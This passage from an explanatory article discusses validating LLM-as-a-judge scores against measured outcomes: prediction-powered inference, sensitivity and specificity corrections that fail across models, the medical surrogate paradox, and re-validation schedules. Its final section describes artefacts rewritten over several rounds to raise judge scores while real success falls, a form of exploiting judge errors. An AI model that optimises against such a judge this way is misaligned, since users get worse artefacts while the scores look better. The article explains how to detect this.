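| 0.70 | 1.96 times | 392 |
| 0.90 | 5.26 times | 1,053 |

The overall correlation, which includes differences between tasks, is the one that matters for estimating an average. With Landesberg's judge, 200 measured outcomes would therefore estimate average quality as precisely as 257 would without it, even though the judge was weak at picking the best answer to a single question.

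The weight w matters for weaker judges. If scores and outcomes are equally spread out and their correlation is 0.47, using w = 1 gives a variance 6% higher than ignoring the judge. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when r² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and too poor to use when r² is below 0.2. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 labels.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same mathematics to plan studies that rely on human ratings, and the calculation also applies to outcomes. Suppose a developer wants the precision of 200 measured outcomes and the judge's r² is 0.70. With 2,000 judged artefacts, the developer needs only 65 measured outcomes. However many artefacts are judged, the developer still needs at least 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.70).

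Kim also considers measuring more outcomes for the kinds of artefact that the judge predicts poorly. In the designs tested, this reduced the number of measurements by at most 12.9%, so a simple random sample loses little efficiency. The plan depends on knowing r² in advance, and if a pilot study overestimates it, the final result will be less precise than planned.

### When the corrections fail

A correction measured on one system's outputs may be wrong for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer multiple-choice questions. Judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key gave each model's true accuracy.

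The table shows the estimated accuracy of Gemma minus that of Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Maths (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) | 95% interval for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity measured on Qwen only | −8.9 | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity measured on each model | −3.7 | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
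| Prediction-powered inference for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the judge's raw verdicts placed it well behind. The correction measured only on Qwen more than doubled the error, and its interval excluded the true value by a wide margin.

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's. When both models share one sensitivity (s) and specificity (c), the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by (s + c − 1). For Qwen that divisor was 0.38, which turns a raw difference of −12.7 into a corrected difference of about −33. The correction therefore magnified a difference that came from the judge's bias.

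Measuring each model separately removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was more than 100 points wide. On Gemma's biology answers, s + c − 1 was only 0.09, so the verdicts gave almost no information about which answers were correct.

Prediction-powered inference did better because it gives little weight to a judge whose verdicts are uninformative. In biology, it got the direction of the difference right, but its estimate was three times too large and its interval did not contain the true difference. With a judge this weak, the method relies almost entirely on the measured answers, so an unlucky sample may explain the error.

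Fiedler advises reporting sensitivity (s), specificity (c) and s + c − 1 for each system, with intervals, before trusting a corrected comparison. If s + c − 1 clearly differs between the systems, they should not share a correction. A small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In maths, the measured difference in s + c − 1 was within the margin of error, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were almost equal.

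The sensitivity and specificity correction has the advantage of still working when the share of good artefacts changes, as long as the judge's error rates on good and on bad artefacts stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan tested this by choosing labelled samples with too many or too few wins for one side. The correction stayed within 0.7 points of the truth, while their own method, which converts scores into forecasts, was off by up to 14 points. When the labelled sample was representative, their method was more precise, with intervals about a ninth as wide as the correction's.

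### What medicine learned about stand-ins

Drug trials often measure a stand-in, such as blood pressure, because the outcome that matters, such as a stroke, may take years to occur. Doctors call the stand-in a surrogate endpoint, and Landesberg and Narayan treat a judge's score as one.

A surrogate can predict the outcome well even when improving the surrogate makes the outcome worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo.

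In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment a patient received must not improve the prediction of the outcome. For a judge's score to meet this condition, help pages that score 8 must work equally often whichever model wrote them.

Invented numbers show what can happen when this condition fails. Suppose the telephone company replaces the model that writes its help pages, and each model's pages split evenly between two scores:

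| Writer | Success at score 6 | Success at score 8 | Success at score 10 | Average score | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 70% | – | 7 | 60% |
| New model | – | 45% | 65% | 9 | 55% |

Pages with higher scores work more often, both within each model and across all the pages together. Yet changing models raises the average score by 2 points and lowers the success rate by 5 points. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A validation study on the old model's pages would have found a strong correlation but would not have predicted the drop in success.

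Landesberg and Narayan propose a check for each new system. The developer uses one system's results to convert judge scores into forecasts of outcomes, then measures 50 to 200 outcomes for the new system. If the average difference between outcomes and forecasts clearly differs from zero, the developer should redo the conversion or stop using the scores to report average quality.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on five sets of chatbot answers. The forecasts from a standard Llama model were accurate for three other sets but too high by 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1, for answers written to be unhelpful. The judge still ranked those answers last, so only the estimate of their quality was wrong. For the chatbot answers, the outcome was GPT-5's score, but Landesberg and Narayan also tested programs that had real unit tests. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, its forecasts were too high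 by 0.065.

This check is weaker than Prentice's condition, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Comparing forecasts with outcomes separately for low, middle and high scores catches some of these cases. A small sample can also miss a real problem. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error is about 0.08 with 50 outcomes and about 0.04 with 200.

### When to validate again

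The developer should repeat the test after any change to the judge's set-up, such as a new prompt or pass mark. They should also repeat it when a new model starts writing the artefacts or the conditions of use change, for example if a software update moves the router's reset option. Regularly measuring outcomes for a small random sample of artefacts can reveal changes that nobody announced.

A judge needs the most frequent checks against outcomes when developers optimise artefacts against it. If a developer picks the highest-scoring artefact from a fixed pool, it will probably perform worse than its score suggests because of regression to the mean, but it should still be better than average if the judge has some validity. Rewriting artefacts to raise their scores, or training a model to do so, is riskier because it produces artefacts unlike any in the validation sample. Some will score higher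 because of the judge's errors, and each further round of optimisation favours them.

Suppose the telephone company has a model rewrite its help pages in several rounds, keeping the changes that raise the judge's forecast of success:

| Round | Average forecast | Measured success | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
| 1 | 70% | 66% | −4 points |
| 2 | 80% | 67% | −13 points |
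| 3 | 88% | 61% | −27 points |

The forecast rises in every round, but the pages get worse after the second. Without the measured outcomes, the company would publish the round 3 pages. The growing error is already visible in round 2, before the decline.

The company should measure outcomes for the highest-scoring pages, where exploited errors are concentrated, as Lin and colleagues did for the proposals their forecaster rated highest. It also needs outcomes for a random sample of pages to get an unbiased estimate of the average. If the company uses any of these outcomes to update the judge or decide when to stop, it needs new ones for the final test.
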